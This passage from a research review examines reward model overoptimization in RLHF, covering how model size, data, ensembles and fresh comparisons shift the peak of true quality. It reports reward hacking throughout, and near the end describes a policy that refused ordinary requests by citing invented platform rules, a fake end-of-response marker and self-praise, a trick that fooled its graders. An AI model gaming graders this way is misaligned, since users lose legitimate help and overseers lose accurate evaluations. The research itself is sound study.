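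Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), who include some members of the same group, studied which reward errors do harm and showed in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial* that some help. In one of their simulations, the best response earns 1, a mediocre one earns 0.8 and all others earn −1. If the mediocre response is much more common at first, the policy learns to give it almost every time and then takes very long to switch to the best one. A proxy that wrongly scores the mediocre response at −1 prevents this delay, even though the error worsens both validation loss and accuracy.

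They also proved that wrong scores for very unlikely responses have little effect on training, but this guarantee weakens exponentially as training goes on. It therefore covers the early rise in true reward much better than the late fall, so rare errors could still cause overoptimization.

Shang and colleagues then adjusted the accuracy measure so that it doesn't count a misranking as an error if all the worse responses still score below the policy's average. They tested it with 13 reward models and four policies of 1 to 3 billion parameters. The adjusted measure usually predicted the gain in gold score better than ordinary accuracy did, but its correlation with the gain stayed below 0.4 and was sometimes negative.

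Wen and colleagues got 0.61 with PPO, probably because their reward models were all built alike and differed only in label noise. Shang and colleagues deliberately chose a varied set. The equal-loss hypothesis is most believable when the reward models share a family and a training recipe, as Wen and colleagues' did. The GPT-3 proxies of 2022 did too. A developer choosing between an 8-billion-parameter model from one family and a 30-billion-parameter model from another can't rely on the hypothesis.

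### Ensembles add to both

Coste and colleagues tested a third use for the budget, training several proxies and combining their scores. They reused the Pythia proxies, trained on up to 46,000 comparisons, from their reproduction of the 2022 size and data trends. They didn't fit α and β to their curves. Under best-of-n, they had trouble seeing overoptimization with clean labels because they could only go up to n = 12,500, or 8.4 nats. Overoptimization became visible when they flipped 25% of the labels, roughly the rate at which human labelers disagree.

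Each ensemble contained five proxies trained on the same comparisons with different seeds. The team combined their scores in three ways:

- the mean of the five scores
- the lowest of the five (worst-case optimization)
- the mean minus a multiple of the variance between the five (uncertainty-weighted optimization)

Suppose four proxies give a bad response a score of 0 and the fifth gives it 5. The mean is 1, so the error still raises the reward. The lowest score is 0. The uncertainty-weighted score is the mean minus a multiple of the variance, which is 4 here. With a multiple of 0.5, that score is −1, which discourages the policy from producing the response.

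At the largest n, ensembles of 44-million-parameter proxies raised the best-of-n gold score over the average single proxy by up to about 30% with clean labels and up to about 75% with noisy labels. The single proxies had already lost some of their gains by then, so a developer who stopped when the gold score peaked would benefit less from an ensemble. The two conservative ensemble methods showed no overoptimization with either clean or noisy labels, while averaging the proxies' scores led to overoptimization with noisy labels.

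Under PPO, the conservative ensemble methods reduced overoptimization but needed a small KL penalty (coefficient 0.01) to prevent it. A single proxy reward model needed a coefficient of 0.2, which noticeably lowered the gold score. In one test with noisy labels, the ensembles with the small penalty remained stable when training ran for 10,000 steps instead of 3,000.

The benefit did not shrink with larger proxies. The next table shows how often the final uncertainty-weighted policy scored higher under the gold reward model than one trained or selected with a single proxy of the same size. All the proxies were trained on noisy labels.

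| Proxy size | Best-of-n | PPO |
|---|---|---|
| 7 million | 61% | 59% |
| 44 million | 58% | 63% |
| 1.3 billion | 74% | 63% |

At 1.3 billion parameters, simply averaging the scores won 72% of the best-of-n comparisons, so most of that gain didn't require a conservative method.

Ensembles are another reason to doubt that validation loss captures everything relevant to overoptimization. On ordinary responses the members mostly agree, at least with clean labels, so subtracting the variance of their scores should change few rankings and leave accuracy about the same. The penalty grows only when optimization produces responses on which the members disagree. But it can't correct errors that all five members share, and these five began from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues' experiments with pretraining seeds suggest that reward models with a common pretrained model share many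 errors.

### New prompts or more responses per prompt

The kind of data matters as well as the amount. In *Does RLHF Scale?*, Hou, Du and colleagues (2024) trained reward models on math solutions labeled right or wrong. A dataset of 55,000 examples can contain five solutions to each of 11,000 questions or 40 solutions to each of 1,375 questions. At equal dataset size, more questions consistently worked better than more solutions per question. The advantage was larger when the reward model picked the best of 64 solutions than when it picked the best of four, so variety in the questions seems to matter more as optimization gets stronger.

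Aouad and colleagues used 300 pairs for every prompt, so spreading their comparisons over more prompts might well have raised the peaks. For a test set, however, Wen and colleagues predicted policy quality better when they spent the same annotation budget on more responses per prompt instead of more prompts.

Hou and colleagues also compared reward models of 9 billion and 32 billion parameters, trained with nearly the same recipe and data. They used each to train a 9-billion-parameter policy with PPO, sampling either four or 16 responses per prompt. The scores are averages over five benchmarks, mostly of reasoning. Before PPO, the policy scored 50.7.

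| Reward model | 4 responses per prompt | 16 responses per prompt |
|---|---|---|
| 9 billion | 52.3 | 53.0 |
| 32 billion | 53.5 | 53.6 |

The larger reward model improved results by only 0.6 to 1.2 points, and it helped more when the policy was trained on fewer responses. PPO also produced much smaller gains than best-of-n with the same reward models. On AlignBench, a test of general helpfulness in Chinese, the smaller reward model was clearly better. Hou and colleagues think the larger one may have overfitted noise in the human preferences, though they didn't test this. They measured benchmark performance, which leveled off while the reward kept rising, but didn't measure where a gold score peaks. Their results therefore show much more about how a larger reward model helps in an ordinary training run than about how far a developer can optimize against it.

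### What each option costs

Labels, parameters and ensembles cost money at different times. The next table gives rough costs relative to a single proxy, assuming that computation is proportional to the number of parameters and examples.

| Change | Labels | Training the reward model | Scoring each response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten times the comparisons | 10 | 10 | 1 |
| Ten times the parameters | 1 | 10 | 10 |
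| Ensemble of five | 1 | 5 | 5 |

A developer pays for labels once and can reuse them to train a larger reward model later or to train every member of an ensemble. But further gains from buying more labels become much more expensive. Under the √log M law, going from 30,000 to 300,000 comparisons yields about a third of the total rise between 600 and 300,000, and the next tenfold increase yields slightly less. If each comparison cost one dollar, the first increase would cost $270,000 and the second $2.7 million.

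A larger reward model or an ensemble takes more compute to score each response, but the increase is small relative to the total until the reward models approach the size of the policy, which generates the response. The number of parameters that process each response gives a rough estimate of the total compute. With the 1.4-billion-parameter policy that Coste and colleagues used, replacing one 44-million-parameter proxy reward model with five raises the total by 12%. Replacing it with a single 1.3-billion-parameter proxy raises the total by 87%, and replacing it with five of those makes the total about 5.5 times as large.

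By the same rough measure, the larger reward model was the better use of computation in Hou and colleagues' experiments. Scoring four responses per prompt with the 32-billion-parameter model takes a little over half the computation of scoring 16 with the 9-billion-parameter one, including generation, and the resulting policy did slightly better (53.5 against 53.0). The half-point difference could easily be noise, but the setup with the larger model was at least no worse.

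Coste and colleagues argue that ensembles have a further cost advantage, because a larger reward model requires expensive pretraining of a larger model, while an ensemble only requires fine-tuning the same model several times. This argument is decisive for a developer who already uses the largest model available, but it is weaker for others, because open model families often include a larger version that someone else has paid to pretrain. Coste and colleagues compared each ensemble only with single proxies of its members' size, so their comparison doesn't show whether five small proxies beat one proxy five times as large. Their four-member ensembles did almost as well as those with five, so a developer can reduce the compute used for scoring by a fifth with little loss in performance.

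The best trade-off also depends on the optimization method. Reinforcement learning uses the reward model only during training, so even a large ensemble requires no compute after the run ends. A service that applies best-of-n to every user request has to score n responses each time. With enough users, buying more labels and keeping the reward model small can cost less than running a larger one or an ensemble.

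## Tests with human preference labels

With human labels, the developer has no gold score to check at every step and sees only the proxy score. To find out whether the answers are getting better, the developer has to pay people to judge them.

The number of human judgments needed grows quickly. Suppose labelers prefer one checkpoint's answers to a fixed reference 60% of the time, and the next checkpoint's 62%. Telling the two apart with reasonable confidence (a gap of two standard errors) takes about 4,800 judgments of each. Ten checkpoints for each of eight reward models would take nearly 400,000 judgments, more than Aouad and colleagues used to train the proxies with the most data. Most tests with human labels therefore rely on a substitute, such as a second reward model or accuracy on held-out comparisons.

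### The rise and fall under human judgment

Stiennon and colleagues used PPO to train policies that summarize Reddit posts, varying the KL penalty to get several strengths of optimization. They used the same reward model throughout, which had 1.3 billion parameters and was trained on about 47,000 human comparisons. Paid labelers then compared each policy's summaries with human-written ones. Light optimization improved the summaries. Further optimization made them worse while their predicted quality kept rising, and eventually the reward model's predictions were negatively correlated with the labelers' choices.

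So the fall is not an artifact of using a gold reward model. But an experiment with a single reward model can't show how the model's size or the amount of preference data moves the peak.

A second experiment came a little closer. The team used best-of-n, with n up to 2,048 (about 6.6 nats), to pick summaries with three reward models: one with 6.7 billion parameters, one with 1.3 billion, and an earlier 1.3-billion-parameter version trained on about three quarters as many comparisons. They also used ROUGE, an automatic measure of word overlap with a reference summary, to pick summaries. Quality as judged by the labelers peaked sooner and at a much lower level with ROUGE than with any of the reward models.

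That fits the general pattern, since ROUGE is a much poorer measure of quality. Three reward models are too few to fit a trend, though, and the later of the two smaller ones had fresher data as well as more of it. About two thirds of its extra comparisons involved summaries from policies already trained with PPO.

The labelers also judged best-of-n and PPO summaries about equally good when they had the same average proxy score, even though PPO had moved farther in KL distance. The proxy score may therefore be a better scale than KL distance for comparing the two methods.

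### Training on one half of the labels and scoring with the other

The fullest test of reward model size with human labels comes from Anthropic's *Training a Helpful and Harmless Assistant with Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Bai, Jones and colleagues, 2022). Crowdworkers chatted with language models, mostly ones with 52 billion parameters, and chose between two responses at each turn. Some asked for help and chose the more helpful response, while others tried to provoke bad behavior and chose the more harmful one.

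The team split about 140,000 of these comparisons in half and trained a separate reward model on each half. They optimized a policy against one, the training reward model, and scored the policy's responses with the other, the test reward model. Both scores should rise if the policy really improves, but only the training score should rise if the policy exploits a mistake that the training reward model learned from its half of the data.

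The models came in seven sizes from 13 million to 52 billion parameters, each roughly four times as large as the one before. The team ran the experiment in two ways:

- With a fixed reward model, all seven policies trained against the same 52-billion-parameter reward model.
- With matched sizes, each policy trained against a reward model of its own size.

Test reward models of all seven sizes scored every policy throughout training, giving 49 sets of scores for each version.

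In every case, the training and test scores agreed early on and then separated, with the training score higher. In the run the team highlighted, the scores separated after about 150,000 training samples. During the early phase, the score rose roughly in proportion to the square root of the KL distance. According to Bai and colleagues, this is because a small change in the policy changes the reward in proportion to the size of the change, but changes the KL distance in proportion to the square of that size.

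A test score may still be rising when it starts to lag behind the training score, so the point where the two separate can't be taken as its peak. In the synthetic experiments, the gold score lagged behind the proxy score well before it started to fall. The policies in these runs could also write at most 32 tokens per response, which left little room for the padding that heavily optimized policies often produce.

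Bai and colleagues concluded that larger reward models are more robust. Their best evidence is that policies trained against small reward models eventually scored poorly on the 52-billion-parameter test reward model.

Gao and colleagues point out that Bai and colleagues enlarged the policy along with the reward model, which is true of the matched-size runs. Small policies also had a disadvantage, because nearly all the comparisons contained responses from 52-billion-parameter models and a small policy's responses were therefore unlike the reward models' training data. Some of the runs became unstable, and Bai and colleagues cut them short.

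The runs with a fixed reward model include the same seven policy sizes, so a 13-million-parameter policy trained against a reward model of its own size can be compared with one trained against the largest reward model. This comparison relies on scores from the largest test reward model, which was the same size as the largest training reward model and probably started from the same pretrained model. Eisenstein and colleagues found that a reward model overrates responses chosen by another reward model with the same pretraining, so the scores may be too high for the policy trained against the larger reward model.

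The team's other evidence is that scores from larger test reward models rose more steeply with policy size. This is less convincing, because it concerns how sharply the reward models distinguish policies, not how well they withstand optimization. Even the sharper distinction is uncertain, because the team compared reward models by subtracting each one's average score on a common set of responses, which fixes the zero point but not the scale. A reward model could therefore give a steeper slope just by spreading its scores more widely.

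Bai and colleagues warned that the split-data experiments are not conclusive, because the training and test reward models may fail in the same way. Both learned from the same pool of crowdworkers, who often preferred responses containing web links that didn't work. Both models could therefore learn to reward invented links, and both scores would then rise as the policy invented more of them.

Suppose, for example, that each reward model's score is the sum of true quality (variance 1), an error that both models share (variance 0.25) and an error of its own (variance 0.25), all independent and normally distributed. When optimization raises the training score by 3 points, the test score rises by 2.5 and true quality by only 2. The training score then overstates the gain in quality by 1 point, but the gap between the two scores is only 0.5 points because the shared error raises both.

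### Checking the scores against crowdworkers

Shared errors matter less when people are the judges. Bai and colleagues had crowdworkers compare snapshots from a later training run and converted their choices into Elo ratings. One point of reward model score corresponds to about 174 Elo points, so a two-point lead in reward model score predicts a 348-point Elo lead and an 88% win rate.

The crowdworkers' ratings showed that the policy improved considerably during training, but the reward model had predicted much larger gains. Some of the gap came from the prompts. During training, the reward model scored single responses to conversations that other models had written, while the crowdworkers held whole conversations with snapshots of the policy. Using the reward model to score the crowdworkers' conversations closed a substantial part of the gap. Counting only which response scored higher, and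 not by how much, made little further difference.

The remaining gap is more direct evidence of overoptimization than the split-data test provides. It includes errors that two reward models would share, but not errors that crowdworkers make, such as preferring dead links. The team didn't repeat the check across reward model sizes, so the results don't show whether a larger reward model narrows the gap.

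### How accuracy on human labels scales

Accuracy on held-out comparisons needs no policy training and no new labels, so there is much more evidence about it. For the helpfulness comparisons, Bai and colleagues fitted

accuracy ≈ 0.72 + 0.007·log(P / 10¹¹) + 0.015·log(M / 80,000)

where P is the number of parameters and M the number of comparisons. With natural logarithms, doubling the parameters adds about 0.5 percentage points and doubling the comparisons adds about 1.0.

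Stiennon and colleagues found nearly the same gain as Bai and colleagues from doubling the data (1.1 points), but a much larger gain from doubling the reward model's size (about 1.8 points). They tested seven reward models with 160 million to 13 billion parameters. Matching the benefit of twice as many comparisons would take 4.4 times as many parameters by the formula from Bai and colleagues, but only 1.5 times as many by the figures from Stiennon and colleagues.

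How accuracy changes with reward model size seems to depend on the dataset. When Bai and colleagues trained their own reward models on the summarization comparisons, accuracy no longer followed a simple trend and changed quite sharply between a few hundred million and a few billion parameters. They suggested this might be because a model with about 6 billion parameters had generated the summaries.

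Meta's *Llama 2* (2023) extended the range of dataset sizes to more than 1.4 million human comparisons. Larger reward models were more accurate with the same amount of data, and accuracy was still rising at the full dataset size. But the comparisons were collected in weekly batches, using responses from successively better policies, so the amount of data and its source changed together.

Absolute accuracy is hard to compare between datasets because it depends heavily on how many close calls the test set contains. On Meta's helpfulness test set, its helpfulness reward model had an overall accuracy of 63.2%. It agreed with labelers on 80.7% of the pairs where they rated one response significantly better, but on only 54.7% of those where they were unsure or saw a negligible difference.

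Disagreement among humans also limits how accurate a reward model can be. The next table shows how often labelers in the summarization project agreed with one another and with two reward models about which of two summaries from the same policy was better.

| Policy that wrote the summaries | Another labeler | 1.3B reward model | 6.7B reward model |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.3B, before optimization | 68.6% | 65.8% | 70.8% |
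| 6.7B, before optimization | 70.8% | 67.5% | 69.7% |
| 6.7B, after PPO | 60.4% | 57.4% | 62.3% |

Both reward models were less accurate on the optimized policy's summaries. Labelers also agreed less on these summaries (though the agreement figure has a standard error of about 6 points), so part of the drop probably comes from the comparisons being harder. The larger reward model was 2 to 5 points more accurate in all three rows, and there is no clear sign that its advantage grew after optimization. But PPO had trained the policy against the 6.7-billion-parameter reward model, which puts that model at a disadvantage in the last row.

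The larger reward model was only slightly less biased toward longer summaries. Stiennon and colleagues had labelers improve summaries with small edits, then checked whether other people preferred the edited version. When the edit shortened the summary, people preferred the edited version 76% of the time, while the smaller reward model scored it higher 64% of the time and the larger one 66%.

### Recent work with human labels

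Since 2025, developers have increasingly mixed human labels with labels from models. *Skywork-Reward-V2* (2025) describes a set of 26 million comparisons, built by combining human verification with language model judges that follow the human preferences. Its reward models have 0.6 billion to 8 billion parameters. The reward models in *WildReward* (2026) learned from feedback in real users' conversations, without any annotated pairs, and matched or outperformed conventional reward models on benchmarks.

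*Command A* (2025) describes how the company Cohere trained a commercial language model and its reward model. The reward model first trained on about 4 million lower-quality comparisons, which an ensemble of reward models had relabeled. It then trained on about 350,000 high-quality comparisons, with labels based partly on how strongly people preferred one response. Performance collapsed after a second pass over the same data, which the developers attribute to memorization. In the 2022 synthetic experiments, four passes over 2,000 comparisons did not help, but they did not cause a collapse either.

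These projects mainly report benchmark accuracy, which doesn't show where quality peaks during optimization. Razin and colleagues found that a more accurate reward model doesn't necessarily train a better policy. Using human preference data, Bai and colleagues found that accuracy fell when both responses had high scores. Their final reward model was right on 74% of held-out pairs from the initial language model, 70% from best-of-n and 67% from policies trained with reinforcement learning. Average accuracy on ordinary responses therefore overstates a reward model's accuracy on responses from a heavily optimized policy.

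### Fresh comparisons at equal quantity

One remedy for overoptimization is to collect comparisons from the optimized policy and train a new reward model on them. For reinforcement learning, Gao and colleagues predicted that k such rounds would score β·d·log k higher on the gold reward than a single run over the same total distance d, provided that α and β stay constant and the distances add up. For example, with invented coefficients α = 1 and β = 0.5, a single run to d = 4 is past its peak and scores 1.23. Two rounds covering the same distance would score 2.61, and four would score 4.0.

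Gao and colleagues assumed that the distances add up, based on how KL distance grew in their PPO runs. They warned that the prediction must fail when k is large, because the underlying formula does not hold at short distances. With four rounds in this example, each round covers d = 1, where the formula gives a gain of α regardless of β.

For the coefficients to stay constant, each round also needs a reward model about as good as the first. That would normally take a full new set of comparisons, so four rounds would use about four times as many labels as one. The formula therefore can't show whether fresh comparisons are better than the same number of old ones.

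Bai and colleagues tested this directly. They trained one 52-billion-parameter policy using about 44,000 helpfulness comparisons of responses from the original language model. For the other, they used the same total number, divided equally among three sources:

- the original language model
- the same kind of model with best-of-n selection (usually n = 16)
- policies trained with reinforcement learning, which the team had updated about once a week for five weeks

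Each policy had its own reward model, and all training settings were the same. Crowdworkers clearly preferred the policy trained with the mixture. An earlier test had a similar result, but in that test the policy with fresh data also had about 20% more comparisons and better training settings.

This is probably because newer policies write better responses. Training on comparisons between these responses helps the reward model distinguish good answers from very good ones, which it must do as optimization proceeds. Optimized policies tend to write less varied responses, so the team deployed several snapshots at once to keep the data diverse.

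The experiment doesn't fully isolate the effect of where the responses came from. Bai and colleagues think the quality of their crowdworkers probably improved during the project, so the newer comparisons may have had better labels. Many of the training prompts came from the comparisons, so the two policies were also trained on different prompts. The Elo ratings compare snapshots from training but don't show how much farther the peak had moved.

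A simulation by Wolf and colleagues avoids the problem of changing labelers, because the same gold reward model labeled every round. In two variants, the fourth-round reward model trained on the same number of comparisons as the first-round one. One variant used only the newest comparisons, and the other used a sample from all four rounds. In both, the gold score stayed above its starting value at KL distances where it had fallen below that value with the first-round reward model. The sample from all rounds did slightly better than the newest data alone, so older comparisons still seem to be useful.

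Meta followed the same approach on a larger scale for *Llama 2*. It collected new comparisons from the latest policy before each round of tuning, because a reward model's accuracy can drop quickly on responses from a policy it hasn't seen. Meta also checked the policy with a separate reward model trained on public datasets. The two reward models' scores had not diverged, and Meta suggested that the repeated updates might be why.

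In *Efficient Exploration at Scale*, Asghari, Chute and colleagues (2026) updated both the reward model and the policy as labels arrived, and used the reward model's uncertainty to guide which responses to compare. With fewer than 20,000 labels, their method matched conventional training on 200,000. They expect a million labels with their method to match a billion with conventional training, but this extrapolates to at least fifty times as many labels as their method used in that comparison.

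Fresh data accounts for only part of the tenfold saving, because the method also changes how the policy learns and explores. The tenfold figure also makes the improvement in quality look larger than it is, because returns to data diminish quickly.

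## Whether the gains continue in the largest reward models

Most of the evidence about the peak comes from reward models that are small by current standards. The 2022 size sweep by Gao and colleagues stopped at 3 billion parameters, and Aouad and colleagues measured the diminishing returns to data with proxies of up to 4 billion. Two other studies from 2026 tracked the gold score with reward models of up to 14 billion parameters, and the larger ones generally still gave higher peaks. Above that size, the evidence extends to 72 billion parameters, but it consists mainly of validation loss, benchmark scores and the results of ordinary training runs, which don't show where the peak lies. Anthropic's 52-billion-parameter reward models from 2022 are a partial exception, though a second reward model of the same size did the grading.

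### Peaks up to 14 billion parameters

Both 2026 studies used generative reward models, which output their verdict as text instead of producing a number from a special final layer. In *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned Qwen3 models with 1.7, 4, 8 and 14 billion parameters to score responses from 0 to 9. Their gold reward model was gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model with about 120 billion parameters. It supplied the scores for training the proxies and later graded the policies.

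This gold reward model resembles its proxies much less than the one in the 2022 sweep did. It is more than eight times as large as the largest of them and comes from another developer. (It is a mixture-of-experts model, which uses only some of its parameters for each token, so the ratio overstates the difference somewhat.)

The team trained three policies of 4 to 8 billion parameters against these proxies for up to 1,200 steps, with no KL penalty. They used group relative policy optimization (GRPO), a reinforcement learning method that compares each response's reward with the average for several responses to the same prompt. Larger proxies generally delayed the fall in gold score and raised its peak, but none prevented the fall. By the end of training, most policies were getting the maximum score of 9 from their proxy, while the gold score had dropped badly.

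Liu and colleagues measured the delay in training steps, not KL distance, so part of it may be because policies move more slowly when trained against a larger proxy, as they did in Coste and colleagues' PPO runs. Slower movement wouldn't explain the higher peaks, though.

Raychev, Lile and Rafailov (2026), in *Scaling Laws for Generative Reward Models*, studied creative writing. They made a gold reward model by training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen3 model to predict which of two Reddit stories had received more votes. It was correct for 79% of held-out pairs. They used this model to relabel about 22,000 other pairs, then trained proxy reward models of 0.6 billion to 14 billion parameters on those labels.

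To train a policy, they had it write two stories for each prompt and used the proxy to pick the better one. They then trained the policy on that choice with an online version of direct preference optimization. They saved some of the policy's stories every ten steps and later used the gold reward model's comparisons to give each stage of training an Elo rating. The table shows the results for a 4-billion-parameter policy and proxies that picked a story without reasoning first.

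| Proxy parameters | Peak gold Elo | Training step at the peak |
|---|---|---|
| 4 billion | 1488 | 420 |
| 8 billion | 1549 | 460 |
| 14 billion | 1719 | 430 |

The largest proxy's 231-point lead over the smallest in the table means that the gold reward model should prefer stories from the largest proxy's policy to those from the smallest's about 79% of the time. The gains therefore continued well after the reward model had become larger than the policy. Each doubling of the proxy's size added about 145 points to the peak in a fit to all the runs without reasoning. The gains from individual steps were much less even. Doubling from 4 to 8 billion parameters added 61 points, while the smaller step from 8 to 14 billion added 170. Some of this variation is probably chance, since each result comes from a single training run.

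The 8-billion-parameter proxy reached its highest rating at about step 460, where the recorded runs ended, so its real peak may be later and higher. The objection to the 2022 sweep also applies here, because the largest proxy was nearly half the size of a gold reward model from its own family.

A high gold rating didn't guarantee good writing. When the policy and proxy had 4 billion parameters each, 94% of the stories from the stage of training with the highest gold rating had the same opening line.

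### Loss and benchmarks up to 72 billion parameters

Wang and colleagues went much further in both size and data with WorldPM, a set of reward models trained on preferences from public forums. They first compared three sites, using 800,000 pairs of answers from each. A 7-billion-parameter reward model scored 84.4 on the RewardBench benchmark when trained on Stack Exchange data, 77.0 with Reddit data and 69.0 with Quora data. Training only on pairs from Stack Exchange's mathematics board gave 83.3, so a reward model seems to transfer much of what it learns from one subject to others.

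They then collected about 15 million Stack Exchange pairs, treating the answer with more net votes as the preferred one, and trained models with 1.5, 7 and 72 billion parameters for a single pass. The effect on validation loss depended on the kind of test:

- Some tests contained deliberately misleading responses, such as answers with planted factual errors or polished answers to a different question. Loss on these fell as a power law with more data, at every model size.
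- On six tests with objectively correct answers, covering areas such as coding, math and science, the smallest model didn't improve at all. The 7-billion-parameter model improved slightly on two and got worse on some of the harder ones, while the 72-billion-parameter model improved across the board.
- On tests of subjective preference, with labels from people or GPT-4, more data didn't help at any size. The 7- and 72-billion-parameter models did about equally well.

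The improvement on misleading responses is the most relevant to overoptimization, because optimization tends to produce answers that look better than they are. But the tests contain a fixed set of flaws, while optimization pushes a policy toward whatever flaws its own reward model has. A reward model can therefore improve steadily on these tests and still be exploited by a policy trained against it.

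Length explains part of the flat result on subjective tests. Early in training, the reward models picked the right answer 82% of the time when it was longer and only 57% of the time when it was shorter. Accuracy then stayed about the same when the right answer was longer, but rose with the logarithm of the amount of data when it was shorter. More data and larger models both made the scores depend less on length. This supports one of the explanations for the 2022 size trend, that larger proxies rely less on surface cues.

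Crowdworkers and GPT-4 often favor long, heavily formatted answers, so a reward model that has lost this bias agrees with them less. After Wang and colleagues corrected for length and formatting, the 72-billion-parameter model did better than the 7-billion-parameter one on human preferences, but still slightly worse on GPT-4's. More data didn't help even after the correction, and the team has no firm explanation.

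The largest model's training loss fell smoothly until about 12.6 million pairs, then dropped suddenly while the gradients spiked and quickly settled. Wang and colleagues call this a "moment of epiphany" and think the model learned a more general way to represent preferences. That is possible, but the drop happened in one run, and they didn't compare the model's judgments just before and just after it. An easier stretch of data could also lower the training loss. If such jumps are real, a smooth curve fitted to smaller runs would not predict them.

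The team tested these reward models under optimization by having a 7-billion-parameter policy write 256 responses per prompt and using reward models from different stages of training to pick the best response. With the 72-billion-parameter reward model, results on the AlpacaEval benchmark peaked after only 0.6 million preference pairs, while results on Arena-Hard kept improving until 10 million.

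The two benchmarks disagree because they treat length differently. AlpacaEval's uncorrected scores depend strongly on length, while Arena-Hard's grading instructions favor concise answers, and the reward models picked shorter answers as training progressed. The larger reward model was clearly better than the 7-billion-parameter one on Arena-Hard, but on AlpacaEval its advantage appeared only after a correction for length. Best-of-256 reaches only about 4.5 nats of KL divergence, and the team used no larger n, so these results don't show when overoptimization would begin.

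Smoother trends exist for other kinds of loss. Dou, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Pre-Trained Policy Discriminators are General Reward Models*, introduced POLAR, a method that first trains a reward model to recognize whether two responses came from the same language model. Only afterwards does the reward model learn from human rankings. For the first stage, they found

validation loss ∝ N^(−0.0425)

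where N is the number of parameters. Each tenfold increase in size cuts the loss by about 9%. The fit is very close (R² = 0.99), but it covers only five models, with 50 million to 1 billion parameters. The loss also measures how well the model tells language models apart, which is some distance from judging quality and further still from resisting optimization.

### What larger reward models do in ordinary training runs

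POLAR shows that a preference test can reveal little about how useful a reward model is in training. Dou and colleagues released versions with 1.8 billion and 7 billion parameters, which predicted human preferences about equally well. When the team used them to train four policies with PPO, the larger one produced better results every time. They also tested two pairs of reward models from other projects. The table shows how many points the policy's average score on 20 benchmarks rose when the team switched to the larger reward model in each pair.

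| Reward models | InternLM3 8B policy | Llama 3.1 8B policy | Qwen2.5 7B policy | Qwen2.5 32B policy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| POLAR, 1.8B to 7B | +0.6 | +3.6 | +0.6 | +1.9 |
| Skywork-Reward, 8B to 27B | +0.4 | +0.2 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| InternLM2-Reward, 7B to 20B | +0.3 | −0.4 | +1.2 | +1.0 |

Dou and colleagues describe POLAR's gains from size as substantial, which is true for one policy and perhaps a second. For the other two, roughly tripling the size of the reward model made little difference. Many of the twelve changes are small enough to be noise, but eleven are positive, so a larger reward model probably helps a little in an ordinary run.

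The training method mattered more than the reward model's size. Policies trained with POLAR's 7-billion-parameter model scored 2 to 7 points higher than those trained with a 72-billion-parameter WorldPM model fine-tuned on a public preference dataset. The comparison favors POLAR, because it compares each response with a reference answer, while the WorldPM model scores the response alone. The InternLM3 policy averaged 60.5 when trained with the 72-billion-parameter model. With a 7-billion-parameter reward model that lacked POLAR's pretraining, it averaged 59.7 without reference answers and 60.8 with them, so adding the references was enough to close the gap. Adding the pretraining as well raised the average to 63.2.

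Better training also made reward model size less important, at least for that policy. The 7-billion-parameter reward model beat the 1.8-billion-parameter one by 2.1 points without pretraining or references, but by only 0.6 points with both.

Well-chosen data can make up for a large difference in model size on benchmarks too. In *Skywork-Reward-V2*, a 1.7-billion-parameter reward model trained on carefully filtered comparisons scored higher on average across seven benchmarks than the best earlier 70-billion-parameter model. The 8-billion-parameter version ranked first among open reward models on all seven. Aouad and colleagues measured diminishing returns from collecting more comparisons of the same kind, so their results don't rule out large gains from better comparisons.

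Results on known exploits are similar. Among the eight reward models tested in *HARVE*, the largest, with 20 billion parameters, came third. On average, it preferred the good response to the altered one in 79.9% of pairs, while two Skywork models with 3 billion and 8 billion parameters did so in 82.8% and 84.1%. According to the paper's text, the 20-billion-parameter model loses to both in most categories, but in the reported results it scores higher than each of them in six of the thirteen categories and lower in five. It was weakest on polished answers to a slightly different question, which it preferred to the good response in about a third of cases.

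Because the families and training data differ, models from the same developer make a fairer comparison. The 1.8-billion-parameter version of the 20-billion-parameter model averaged only 70.0%. In the second Skywork series, the 0.6-billion-parameter model averaged 67.5% and the 3-billion-parameter model 82.8%, although they started from different base models. Size seems to help against known exploits when the rest of the training setup stays roughly the same.

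Wang and colleagues, most of whom worked on Alibaba's Qwen team, used two 72-billion-parameter reward models to train QwQ-32B, a policy less than half that size. Both reward models learned from the company's own preference data, but one started from WorldPM. That one gave better results on all five internal benchmarks, with gains of 1 to 8 points and the largest in coding, so forum data was still useful at 72 billion parameters. The team didn't report a run with a smaller reward model, so the results don't show how much the size contributed.

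Developers can now check many math and coding answers with fixed rules, so they need reward models mainly to judge subjective qualities. In the WorldPM tests, more forum data helped least with these qualities.

### Does reasoning before scoring act like added size?

A reward model can also use more computation by reasoning about a response before scoring it. On held-out data, this works much like making the model larger. Liu and colleagues trained 8-billion-parameter reward models to reason at three lengths. On a scale where 0 is chance and 100 is perfect, agreement with the gold reward model was 79.9 with an average of 43 tokens of reasoning, 86.0 with 200 and 89.3 with 982. A 14-billion-parameter model that didn't reason scored 87.8.

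Reasoning and size had different effects under optimization. The next table shows whether policies trained with each reward model were overoptimized according to the gold score.

| Reward model | Agreement with gold model | Overoptimization by gold score |
|---|---|---|
| 14B, no reasoning | 87.8 | Yes |
| 14B, no reasoning, with grading criteria from the gold model | 89.7 | Yes |
| 8B, reasoning learned by reinforcement learning alone | 86.0 | Yes |
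| 4B, reasoning first copied from the gold model | 85.9 | No |
| 8B, reasoning first copied from the gold model | 89.3 | No |

In these results, agreement on held-out responses doesn't predict whether the gold score falls. It fell for the 14-billion-parameter model with grading criteria, which had the highest agreement, but not for the 4-billion-parameter model in the table, which had the lowest.

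The gold scores rose slowly for about 700 to 1,000 steps and then shot up, but this didn't mean the answers were getting better. The team read the answers of the Llama policy trained with the 4-billion-parameter model and found that it had learned to refuse ordinary requests. Asked for an essay on good habits, it replied that platform rules prohibited writing essays. It then added a fake end-of-response marker, a note praising the refusal, and an invented rule banning what the user had asked for. The policy did this consistently in more than 100 examples.

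The gold reward model gave these answers high scores, even after the team rewrote its instructions to warn against the trick. So the policy had overoptimized the gold reward model too, and only people reading the answers could see it. This probably explains why copying the gold model's reasoning mattered so much, because a proxy that reasons like the gold model is likely to make the same scoring errors. The trick also worked on GPT-4.1, the grader for Arena-Hard, which rated the policy's creative writing above the benchmark's baseline about 90% of the time.

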